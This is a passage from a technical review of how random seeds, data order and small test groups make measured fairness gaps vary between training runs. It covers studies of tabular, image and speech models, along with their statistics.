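Summers and Dinneen, and also Jordan, trained image classifiers and found that changing the initial weights produced about as much spread in accuracy as changing the data order. Ganesh and colleagues measured fairness gaps in much smaller networks and found that almost all of the variance came from data order.

### Separating data order from initial weights

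Ganesh and colleagues compared women and men on three tasks:

| Task | Examples | Input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Folktables, California) | 195,665 | 10 features | Earns more than $50,000 |
| Employment (Folktables, California) | 378,817 | 16 features | Has a job |
| CelebA | 202,599 | Features from a pre-trained image network | Is smiling |

For each task they trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units for 300 epochs, using a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001. They used the same training and test data in every run. Runs with the same two seeds gave identical results, so implementation noise did not affect the findings.

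They trained 50 networks varying both the initial weights and the data order, 50 varying only the initial weights, and 50 varying only the data order. On the income task, the average odds gap at epoch 300 ranged from roughly 6 to 9 percentage points when both varied. Changing only the data order gave an equally wide range, but changing only the initial weights gave a much narrower one. Overall performance hardly changed, with F1 scores staying between about 79% and 80%. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds.

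Performance had settled by epoch 100, but the fairness gap kept changing from one epoch to the next. Ganesh and colleagues therefore measured how the gaps in each pair of runs correlated over epochs 100 to 300. A correlation of 1 means that the two gaps rise and fall together, and 0 means that their movements are unrelated.

| Setting | Same data order, new initial weights | Same initial weights, new data order |
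|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Income, batches of 16 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Income, learning rate 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Income, hidden layers of 2,048 and 64 units | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Income, 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The 0.94 gives a rough idea of how little the initial weights mattered. Let $m(t)$ be the part of the gap at epoch $t$ that all runs with the same data order share, and let $e_i(t)$ be the part peculiar to run $i$. If these parts vary independently, and $e_i$ has the same variance in every run, the correlation between two runs is

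$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{\operatorname{Var}(m) + \operatorname{Var}(e)} = 0.94$$

So only about 6% of the variance remains when the data order is fixed, and the standard deviation falls to about a quarter of its full value ($\sqrt{0.06} = 0.24$). A constant difference between runs doesn't affect a correlation, but the narrow range at epoch 300 suggests such differences were small. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' image classifier, by contrast, fixing the data order and augmentation barely reduced churn.

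The correlation of 0.04 between runs with the same initial weights is weaker evidence, because two such runs might have similar average fairness gaps and still show a correlation near 0 if their gaps rose and fell at different times.

Ganesh and colleagues seeded dropout with the epoch number, so every run should have dropped units in the same pattern. Their dropout runs therefore show what happens when dropout makes training more stable, but they don't test whether dropout itself causes variance.

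### How recent batches move the gap

The case with one weight and two training examples shows how training can erase the effect of a network's starting point. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update halves the influence of everything before it. If two runs start with weights 8 apart and use the same examples in the same order, their weights are less than 0.01 apart after ten updates. But swapping the last two examples changes the final weight by 0.5, no matter how long training has lasted.

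That model has a single best weight, so every run ends up close to it and keeps moving around it. Something similar may happen in the networks that Ganesh and colleagues trained. They tentatively suggest that separately trained networks may reach solutions that differ only in how their hidden units are arranged. When they extended one run to 3,000 epochs, the fairness gap never settled.

They attribute the movement in the fairness gap to the makeup of recent batches. Suppose women who earn more than $50,000 make up 15% of the training data. A batch of 128 contains 19 of them on average, but 15 or 23 would be common. When a batch contains more than usual, the update pushes the network towards predicting high incomes for similar women. Most predictions stay the same, but some close to the cut-off flip, and later batches can flip them back.

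This can change the fairness gap without much effect on overall performance. If the network predicts high incomes for more women, it gets more of the women with high incomes right and more of those with low incomes wrong, and these effects partly cancel out in an overall score. But if women started with lower true and false positive rates than men, both differences shrink, and so does the average odds gap.

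Ganesh and colleagues looked for this instability by counting people whose predictions changed at least once after epoch 100. On the income task, high-earning women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and the share of them whose predictions changed was almost twice as large as in any other group. The smallest group also had the most changes on the other two tasks.

They also estimated the network's uncertainty about each person in two ways. They left dropout on during prediction, which makes the output vary slightly each time, and they trained a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. With each method, they made 1,000 predictions per person and measured the spread. High-earning women had the most uncertain predictions under both methods.

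These comparisons don't separate a group's size from how hard its members are to classify. High-earning women are a minority among women, so a network that uses sex as a feature may make less confident predictions about them even with plenty of data.

The best evidence for the influence of recent batches comes from an experiment in which Ganesh and colleagues changed those batches directly. They took 1,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of partly trained networks, from different epochs of 50 runs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. The networks' fairness gaps became more similar as the number of shared batches rose to 200, less than a fifth of an epoch.

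The gaps also moved in a predictable direction. When the shared batches came from the end of an epoch that had produced an unusually small gap in another run, the gaps of all these networks became small. Batches from the end of an epoch with an unusually large gap made them large. Training the networks for one whole epoch in the same random order also removed much of the spread. Their earlier training had differed widely, so it can't have mattered much.

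### Choosing the data order

If recent batches matter this much, a developer should be able to change the gap by reordering the data. Ganesh and colleagues tested this by training finished networks for one more epoch, still using each person's record once. They made as many batches as the data allowed with a chosen ratio of high-earning to low-earning women, put those batches at the end of the epoch, and put the remaining records at the start.

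A ratio of 1:1 reduced the gap about as much as two established mitigation methods did. One, reweighing, gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rare in the data. The other adds a term to the loss that penalizes unequal error rates. A ratio of 1:3 made the gap larger, even in networks trained with one of these methods. Someone who controlled only the order of the data could therefore make a model less fair without adding, removing or altering any records.

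The method can also overshoot. When Ganesh and colleagues applied the 1:1 order to networks trained with reweighing, the gap grew, this time to the disadvantage of men.

Random shuffling is a much weaker intervention. The last 200 batches contain 25,600 people, so if high-earning women make up 15% of the data, their share of those batches would typically differ from 15% by only about 0.2 percentage points. The mix of people varies much more over the last few batches. If that variation explains the differences between ordinary runs, those few batches must have a large effect.

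### Using checkpoints in place of repeated runs

The software reshuffles the data every epoch, so each epoch trains the model on a new random sequence of batches. Ganesh and colleagues argue that if this sequence largely determines the fairness gap, measuring the gap after each epoch of one run should give the same distribution as measuring it at the end of many runs. Getting 50 checkpoints from one run takes a fiftieth of the training time needed for 50 runs.

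A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the final fairness gaps of 200 runs with the gaps from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. For each possible gap, the test calculates the share of each set at or below that value, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. Here that difference was 0.07, with a p-value of 0.712.

This p-value is the probability of seeing a difference of at least 0.07 if both sets came from the same distribution. Ganesh and colleagues incorrectly describe it as the probability that both sets came from the same distribution. A high p-value means the results are compatible with equal distributions, but they may also be compatible with unequal ones.

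With about 200 scores in each set, the difference has to reach roughly 0.14 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true distributions were both normal with the same mean, but one had a standard deviation 1.5 times the other's, the largest difference between them would be only 0.10, and the test could easily miss it. The observed difference of 0.07 is what we'd get if the standard deviations differed by a third. To show that checkpoints are a good substitute, a researcher would have to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable and show that the data rule out anything larger.

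The test also treats the scores as independent, although consecutive checkpoints come from the same run. That may not matter much here because the effect of earlier training on the networks fades so quickly, but it could matter in other settings.

For an epoch chosen at random from the later part of training, the variance of the gap has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{runs}}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{\text{epochs}}(G)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_{\text{runs}}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{epochs}}[G]\right)$$

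A developer can use checkpoints from one run to estimate how much the gap moves within that run, but not to estimate $\operatorname{Var}_{\text{runs}}(\mathbb{E}_{\text{epochs}}[G])$, the variance from lasting differences between runs. These differences seem to have been small in the networks Ganesh and colleagues studied. If they are large, a developer who relies on checkpoints will underestimate the gap's variance.

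Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested a similar shortcut for language models in *Signal and Noise*. They trained twenty models of about a billion weights each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary more between runs. The $R^2$, a measure of how closely the two kinds of variation follow each other, was 0.82 for runs with different initial weights and 0.86 for runs with different data orders.

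But $R^2$ could be just as high if scores always varied twice as much between runs as between checkpoints, so a high value doesn't show that the amounts of variation were equal. Heineman and colleagues also averaged each run's scores over its last checkpoints before comparing runs. This removed much of the short-term movement, so the remaining differences were mostly lasting ones, which can't be measured from a single run. Their experiment measured benchmark scores, not fairness gaps.

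Checkpoints can still show that the final figure is unreliable, for example when the gap swings between 6 and 10 points over the last few epochs. But even if the gap is steady, another run could settle at a different level.

### Why image classifiers gave a different answer

The networks of Ganesh and colleagues differ from the image classifiers in several ways, but the learning rate is the most likely reason for the different results. Summers and Dinneen gradually lowered it towards zero, while Ganesh and colleagues apparently kept it at 0.001.

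In the one-weight example, swapping the last two training examples changes the final weight by $2\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The change is 0.5 when $\eta$ is 0.5 and 0.0002 when $\eta$ is 0.01. If the learning rate is almost zero by the end of training, the last batches can barely change the network. The remaining differences between runs must then come from earlier in training, when the networks may have headed towards different solutions.

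Other results from image classifiers fit this explanation. The spread in final accuracy shrank gradually as Summers and Dinneen waited longer before letting a source of randomness vary. If only the last epoch mattered, the spread should have stayed the same until almost the end. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at different points in training and found that earlier changes made the finished network's predictions differ more from those of an unchanged network. In the networks of Ganesh and colleagues, the effect of such a small early change would probably have disappeared.

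Ganesh and colleagues also tried a learning rate of 0.0001 and, separately, batches of 1,024, both of which make training less noisy. After 1,000 epochs the fairness gap became stable, but the F1 score was noticeably lower than usual. Starting with a high learning rate and lowering it later might avoid the drop in F1, but they don't report trying it. In a summary of the study, Ganesh acknowledges that their networks were small, and that the effect of recent batches might not persist with the lower learning rates and larger batches common in training very large models.

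Network size may also matter. If each feature is a single input, the income network has fewer than 1,000 weights and about 137,000 training examples, which leaves it less room to reach different solutions than a large image classifier has. But size can't easily explain everything, because the result hardly changed when Ganesh and colleagues used a network with hidden layers of 2,048 and 64 units and about 150,000 weights. The type of data doesn't seem decisive either, since the result was similar on CelebA, which consists of photographs. However, the CelebA task trained only a small network on top of a large image network that stayed fixed.

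Data order may also affect fairness gaps more than it affects accuracy. Recent batches can shift predictions for one group up or down while overall accuracy barely changes. Neither Summers and Dinneen nor Jordan measured fairness gaps, so their results don't rule this out.

### Evidence from larger networks

Forde and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment showed that data order alone can change a fairness gap substantially in a larger network. Every run started from the same weights, so the experiment can't show whether data order matters more than initial weights. Qian and colleagues' fixed-seed runs showed that implementation noise sometimes has a large effect too.

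In a follow-up study with larger networks, *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Ganesh (2023) trained 65 models to classify the gender of people in photographs. Overall accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 93.17%, but accuracy on older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. Those last two percentages match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so the difference may come from five people.

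Changing the seed affected accuracy on Asian people more than changing settings such as the learning rate or the network's design did. However, Ganesh used one seed for all the randomness in training and left it to future work to separate the sources. The study therefore confirms that results for small groups vary between runs of larger networks, but it doesn't show that data order is the reason.

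Ginjala and colleagues also started every run of their speech recogniser from the same pre-trained weights. They found that dropout wasn't the main source of variance. They consider their results consistent with data order being the main source, but they didn't rule out implementation noise.

Other studies have separated the effects of initial weights and data order without measuring fairness gaps, and their results are mixed. An early one, *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech* (2016), agrees with Ganesh and colleagues. It reports that 50 networks with different initial weights but the same data order had very similar losses, and that the losses varied much more when the data order also changed.

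Experiments with language models mostly find that initial weights and data order matter about equally. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) combined every set of initial weights for a model's final layer with every data order. Both had substantial and comparable effects on performance, according to a summary in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). The 2025 study's own experiments gave a similar result for accuracy on data unlike the training data, but neither source affected accuracy on familiar data.

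*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the loss for a language model with 300 million weights. It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from only five models, too few to tell which source was larger. But, as in the image classifiers, the two separate variances add up to much more than the variance when both changed (163% of it).

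*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text contributed most to a model's learning at each stage of training. The broad pattern was the same whichever source of randomness varied, but one of the runs with a new data order deviated a little more. In the image generators of Dufour and colleagues, data order mattered less than initial weights, and much of the effect of data order came from a few runs that went badly.

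A developer therefore can't assume that either source is negligible, and should check which of them a seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, the seed changed the initial weights and dropout but not the data order, so all three runs in each group used the same sequence of batches. The paper acknowledges this and treats its standard deviations as a lower bound on the full variation between seeds. In the income networks of Ganesh and colleagues, keeping the data order fixed would have hidden about three quarters of the fairness gap's standard deviation.

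## Small groups, finite test sets and apparent unfairness

A measured fairness gap can change from run to run even if every run produces an equally fair model, because each group's rate comes from a limited number of test examples. This effect is larger when a group has fewer examples.

### Why a gap is noisier than overall accuracy

If a model gets each person wrong with probability $p$, independently of everyone else, its measured error rate on $n$ people has variance $p(1-p)/n$. A gap is the difference between two measured rates, so their variances add:

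$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}$$

Suppose the true error rate is 10% in both groups, and the test set has 10,000 people from group A and 200 from group B.

| Measured quantity | Test examples | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 10,200 | 0.30 |
| Group A's error rate | 10,000 | 0.30 |
| Group B's error rate | 200 | 2.12 |
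| Gap between the groups | 10,200 | 2.14 |

The true gap is 0, but the measured gap could easily be off by 4 points in either direction. Almost all of the noise comes from group B. Testing another 10,000 people from group A would only lower the gap's standard error from 2.14 to 2.13 points, whereas testing another 200 from group B would lower it to 1.53.

If both groups have the same error rate and the smaller one makes up a fraction $f$ of the test set, the gap's standard error is $1/\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ times that of the overall error rate. This factor is 7.2 in the example and always at least 2, so the gap is noisier than overall accuracy even when the groups are the same size.

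True positive rates are noisier still because they depend only on people with the positive label, such as the few blond men in the CelebA experiment of Zhuang and colleagues. If 30 of the 200 people in group B have the positive label and the model classifies 80% of those 30 correctly, the true positive rate has a standard error of 7.3 percentage points.

### How noise creates apparent unfairness

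Researchers often report the absolute size of the gap, averaged over several runs. Suppose the true gap is 0 and the measured gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3 points. Positive and negative gaps are equally common, so the signed gaps average 0. Taking absolute values makes all of them positive, and their average is

$$\mathbb{E}|d| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

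which is 2.4 points here. More runs don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of 2.4. The inflation fades as the true gap grows:

| True gap (points) | Average absolute gap when $\sigma$ is 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6.1 |

This can hide the benefit of a mitigation method. If a method reduced the true gap from 3 points to 0, the gap would seem to fall by only 1.1 points. A method could also seem to reduce unfairness from 2.4 points to 1.2 by halving the noise, even if the true gap was 0 all along.

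If the 2.4-point gap comes from test-set noise, the models treat the groups equally and the gap is an artefact of measurement. If it comes from training variance, each model does favour one group, though which group it favours changes from run to run.

Averaging each group's rate across runs before calculating the gap greatly reduces the inflation. With 16 runs and independent noise, the standard deviation falls from 3 points to 0.75, so the expected absolute gap is 0.6. But if the test set happens to contain unusually difficult examples from group B, every run will show a similar error, and averaging won't remove it.

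### More groups make it worse

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied measures that summarize differences across many groups, such as the difference between the best-served and worst-served group. They prove that several of these measures overstate the true differences on average, and all six measures in their simulations did so.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for every group, and a researcher tests it on 5,000 people. If there are five groups of 1,000, the highest and lowest measured accuracies will differ by about 2 points on average. With 100 groups of 50, they will differ by about 21 points. As Lum and colleagues point out, a researcher could conclude that a model is less fair across languages than across age groups simply because there are more languages.

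They recommend using the variance of the groups' rates because its inflation has a simple formula. For $K$ groups with true rates $\mu_k$, measured rates $Y_k$ and standard errors $\sigma_k$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}_k(Y_k)\right] = \operatorname{Var}_k(\mu_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

so one can subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance.

A bootstrap confidence interval for the result needs to correct for sampling noise twice. The bootstrap simulates new test sets by resampling the existing one. The existing rates already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds about the same amount again. In a simulation with 100 equally well-served groups, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 attempts, even when Lum and colleagues subtracted the noise once. When they subtracted it twice, the intervals contained the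 true value more than 99% of the time.

The correction changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest group made up 0.1% of the test set, about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age. The corrected intervals included zero for both, so the data were compatible with no difference but didn't rule out a difference.

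Real unfairness can also go undetected when a group is small. With 10,000 people in one group and 200 in the other, a true gap of 4 points would fail to reach significance at the 5% level more than half the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that ignoring estimation error can lead to both false alarms and missed harms, and proposes a test suited to small subgroups. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for a gap from a small labelled sample. Both methods account for test-set noise in a single model, but not for variance between training runs.

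### Jordan's test-set argument

The finite test set also accounts for most of the run-to-run variation in accuracy that Jordan observed on CIFAR-10. Some seeds exceeded 95% accuracy, compared with an average of 94.42%, mostly by luck. The runs in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other half.

The networks' errors on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. Retraining is therefore like tossing a weighted coin for each image, so some runs classify more images correctly than others by chance.

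This leads to an estimate of how much the true error rate varies, using the earlier notation in which $e_i$ is 1 when a model gets test example $i$ wrong:

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\text{true error}) = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(e_i)\right)$$

The sum is the variance that coin tosses alone would produce, and the rest of the observed variance reflects real differences between models. Jordan used this method to estimate that true accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

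Some variation of this kind is unavoidable if a collection of trained networks is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that among images that 30% of the networks call cats, about 30% are cats. Such networks must disagree about ambiguous images. Jordan proves that for such networks, if there are two classes and the networks' true error rates don't vary, the variance of the measured error rate across runs is, on average, the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. The formula closely matched the results on 511 two-class tasks.

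In the example with groups of 10,000 and 200 people and a 10% error rate in both, this formula gives the gap a standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs, if the networks are calibrated within each group. That is less than the 2.14 points from testing one model on new people, because many people in a fixed test set are easy or hard for every model. It is still enough to make equally good models look noticeably different in fairness.

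The argument depends on the models having finished learning. After four epochs, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.56 points, and Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52. Jordan also fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether sentences were paraphrases. The standard deviation of measured error was 0.80 points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger, and the estimates for true error were 0.21 and 2.08.

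### Does the argument apply to fairness gaps?

A small group's accuracy can vary a lot between runs even when overall accuracy is stable. Group B makes up 2% of the example test set. If the true overall accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.033 points, as in Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, and group A's accuracy never changes, group B's could have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. That figure could be larger if the two groups' accuracies moved in opposite directions.

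There is also direct evidence that gaps can vary when accuracy doesn't. Ganesh and colleagues used particular batches to make other networks' gaps smaller or larger. They chose those batches by their effect on validation data, and the effect carried over to separate test data. Luck on Jordan's test images didn't carry over. Ganesh and colleagues split their data at random, so a difference between the training and test populations can't explain the result. Predictions were most uncertain for high-earning women, who were a small share of the data but not a small number of people, since the test set had about 39,000 records.

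The learning rate may explain part of the contrast, since Jordan lowered it to zero by the end of training. Even with this decay, doubling the peak rate from 0.5 to 1.0 increased Jordan's estimate of the variance in true accuracy fivefold.

Jordan's proofs don't depend on how one defines an error, so researchers can use the same method to check a fairness gap. They need each run's prediction for each test example. They subtract the coin-toss variance of both groups from the variance of the signed gap across runs. If little remains, collecting more test data would be more useful than searching for a fairer seed. The estimate is rough with only a few runs.

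### Underspecification

Models that perform equally well on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good results on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those results then give no reason to prefer one model to another, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed can determine how the model behaves on unfamiliar data.

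A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and in the training data $x_1$ and $x_2$ both always equal the correct answer. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Each update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. A run starting at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), while one starting at (−0.2, 0.2) ends at (0.3, 0.7). The two models agree exactly on new data where $x_1 = x_2$, but for someone with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first predicts 0.7 and the second 0.3.

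D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated versions. Pairs of models disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs but 51% of images from ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

They also trained 100 versions of a BERT model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Every version was between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then tested the models on sentences where the wording settles the answer but a model might rely on gender stereotypes about jobs instead. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

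Their evidence on skin colour shows how hard it is to separate underspecification from the effects of small groups. They trained ten classifiers of skin conditions and found that accuracy on some skin types varied more between models than overall accuracy did. To see whether sample size could explain this, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and measured how much accuracy varied in these random groups.

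D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types and found unusually large variation for only one, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). The p-values for the other three were between 0.29 and 0.54. When there is no real effect, four tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower, and the paper describes the result as exploratory.

### Six seeds in speech recognition

Ginjala and colleagues looked for the same problem in Granite-Speech-2B, a system that converts audio into a compressed series of tokens and uses a language model to write the transcript. They compared the effect of the seed with that of a real design choice, the amount of compression, which earlier work had linked to unequal performance across accents. Their settings ranged from 168 tokens per ten seconds of speech down to 63.

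Every run started from the same released weights and adapted part of the system for one epoch on 460 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. Five of the 14 runs used the same seed, each with a different compression setting. The other nine repeated three of those settings with more seeds, including six seeds at the standard setting.

The test data were Common Voice and Fair-Speech, a set of 26,471 recordings labelled with speakers' ethnicity, gender, age, first language and socioeconomic status. Each group's word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The main measure, the normalised gap, is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates divided by the overall rate.

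The coin-toss variation that Jordan describes could account for at most about 6% of the variance between seeds in the word error rate for Black speakers. That rate has a range of 4.68 points across six runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The 1.76-point bootstrap interval for a single run implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, and independent errors of this kind should vary less than that between runs on a fixed test set.

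Fair-Speech doesn't identify speakers, so the interval is too narrow if many recordings come from the same people. Ginjala and colleagues could resample whole speakers in their enlarged accent test set, and the spread between seeds there was still 8.9 times the interval.

### Comparing the seed with a design choice

To compare the effects of seed and compression, Ginjala and colleagues ran every combination of three seeds and three compression settings, nine runs in all. Variation counts towards the seed if a seed has a similar effect at every compression setting, and towards compression if a setting has a similar effect with every seed. The remaining variation is interaction between the two or noise.

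| Groups compared | Measure | Seed | Compression | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Normalised gap | 85.3% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| Accent | Normalised gap | 91.0% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Ethnicity | Highest rate / lowest rate | 53.2% | 40.6% | 6.2% |
| First language | Highest rate / lowest rate | 59.1% | 15.4% | 25.5% |
| Socioeconomic status | Highest rate / lowest rate | 46.3% | 28.0% | 25.7% |
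| Gender | Normalised gap | 9.4% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Age | Normalised gap | 4.9% | 90.8% | 4.3% |

If the nine results were pure noise, the seed and compression would each account for 25% of the variation on average, so the seed's 85.3% share for ethnicity is large. But that share falls to 53.2% when the gap is measured as a ratio of rates instead of the normalised gap, and compression accounts for far more of the variation than the seed does for gender and age.

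Ginjala and colleagues chose the normalised gap for ethnicity as their main measure before seeing any results, which prevented them from picking the most striking measure afterwards. However, they would keep it only if the standard deviation due to the seed was at least 1.5 times that due to compression, and if the ratio stayed above 1.2 whichever seed was dropped, so any main measure they kept was bound to show a large seed effect. They found a ratio of 2.82, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 11.4.

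The reported p-value for the 85.3% is 0.009, from a test that shuffles the seed labels within each compression setting. Nine runs can't produce a p-value that small. The labels can be shuffled in 216 ways, six of which only rename the seeds, so the minimum is 6/216, or 0.028. The reported value presumably comes from a larger set of 12 runs that includes the three extra seeds.

### Other explanations for the spread

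None of the runs had obviously failed. The six seeds' word error rates differed by only 0.04 points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice. A developer using the usual validation score would have chosen the seed with the best audiobook result, which had the worst result on Common Voice. Three seeds of a model with a language model four times as large differed by 0.06 points on the audiobook recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice.

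Adjusting for overall word error rate removed 96% of the variance in the ratio of error rates between accent groups, so differences in overall accuracy seem to explain most of it. The same adjustment left 81% of the variance in the main measure, so most of that variance reflects changes in how the groups compare.

To measure the effect of dropout, Ginjala and colleagues turned it off and retrained with four of the seeds. The standard deviation on the main measure fell to 78% of its previous value, so the variance fell to 61%. On three other measures, the standard deviation fell to between 92% and 96%. Dropout may have contributed to the main result, but four seeds are too few to tell how much.

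They did not control numerical noise from the GPU, but the nine-run comparison suggests that it had little effect on the main measure. Rounding differences change with every run, so they wouldn't make one seed consistently better or worse at all three compression settings. They would mostly add to the 6.4% remainder.

The seed mattered less relative to compression with 960 hours of training data than with 460. The standard deviation across seeds exceeded the standard deviation across compression settings in 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours, but in only 6 at 960. On the main measure, the ratio of the two fell from 2.82 to 1.08. More data didn't always reduce the spread across seeds, which was 1.37 times as large at 460 hours as at 100. Training for three epochs instead of one didn't reduce it either.

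All these estimates rest on very few runs. With six seeds, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured value, assuming normally distributed results, so the calculated number of seeds needed for a fairness comparison is also uncertain. The study also covers only English and one family of models, and adapting a trained model may not produce the same variance as training one from scratch.

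In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a similar problem outside fairness when they adapted a language model to reason in Greek. Three seeds gave average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In a logic test with three possible answers, one model correctly labelled 84.7% of true statements with one seed and 17.3% with another, while its results on the other two answers were unaffected.

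### The shift between training and test data

Jordan's results are compatible with those of Ginjala and colleagues because Jordan's main experiments used test images from the same source as the training images, while Ginjala and colleagues measured fairness on recordings unlike their training data. When they tested on audiobooks, which were like their training data, the results hardly differed between seeds.

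Jordan found the same contrast among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary validation images, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. The variance on the sketches was 58 times that on the validation images. So the choice of seed can make a real difference to accuracy on unfamiliar data even when all the models are about equally accurate on familiar data.

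The weaker seed effect at 960 hours also fits this explanation, because the extra recordings came from a harder part of LibriSpeech and made the training data more varied. But the amount of data also increased, and when Ginjala and colleagues tried to separate variety from quantity, neither effect was statistically significant.

Shift between training and test data can't explain all the variance in fairness gaps. Ganesh and colleagues drew their training and test data from the same source, and so did Qian and colleagues for their "attractive" classifier, whose fairness gap varied far more than test-set noise can explain. Ginjala and colleagues don't report gaps between demographic groups on the audiobooks. Their 0.04-point range shows that overall accuracy was stable, but the errors could still have moved from one group to another.

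## Isolating variance by leaving deep learning out

In a neural network, a fairness gap can change with the training data, the seed or rounding, and these effects interact. Cooper and colleagues isolated the effect of the training data, using mostly older, simpler models that leave little else to vary. They had planned to study batching and example order as well, but changed course when early results showed that average error rates on well-known fairness datasets were already nearly equal between groups, before any attempt to reduce the gap.

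### Varying only the training sample

Most of their results come from logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on a person's features, and each path ends in a prediction. A random forest trains many trees on random variations of the data and combines their predictions.

Cooper and colleagues chose each model's settings in an initial search and then kept them fixed. They also avoided optimisers that train on random batches and instead used L-BFGS, which computes each update from the whole training set, so there is no data order to vary. Growing a random forest still involves random choices, so variance is less completely isolated for these models unless a seed fixes those choices.

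To vary the training data, Cooper and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the training set. From $n$ training records, they drew $n$ at random, putting each one back before the next draw. A given record has a chance of $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%, of never being drawn, so each resample contains about 63% of the original records, some more than once. They usually drew 101 resamples, trained one model on each, and tested all 101 models on the same people. They repeated this with five or ten different train/test splits.

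In the notation $G(D, s, u, T)$, this method varies $D$ within each split, while $s$ and $u$ have almost no effect. It therefore estimates the variation between training samples, which retraining on one dataset doesn't measure. The estimate is approximate because resampling can't produce kinds of people who are missing from the original data, and because a resample has fewer distinct records than a fresh sample of the same size would. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap tends to overestimate error.

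Because the seed plays so little role, the results don't measure how much variance deep learning would add. The 101 models also use the same settings, so comparing them can't show how much depends on a developer's choices. Cooper covers arbitrariness from human decisions in a separate chapter of the dissertation.

### Measuring disagreement about one person

Self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same learning process give a person the same prediction. Suppose that $B_0$ of $B$ models predict 0 for someone and $B_1$ predict 1. There are $B(B-1)$ ways to pick one model and then a different one. The two disagree if the first predicts 0 and the second 1, which can happen in $B_0B_1$ ways, or if the first predicts 1 and the second 0, which can happen in another $B_0B_1$ ways. So

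$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

If 101 models split 50 to 51, this gives

$$1 - \frac{2 \times 50 \times 51}{101 \times 100} = 0.495$$

and if they split 20 to 81, it gives

$$1 - \frac{2 \times 20 \times 81}{101 \times 100} = 0.679$$

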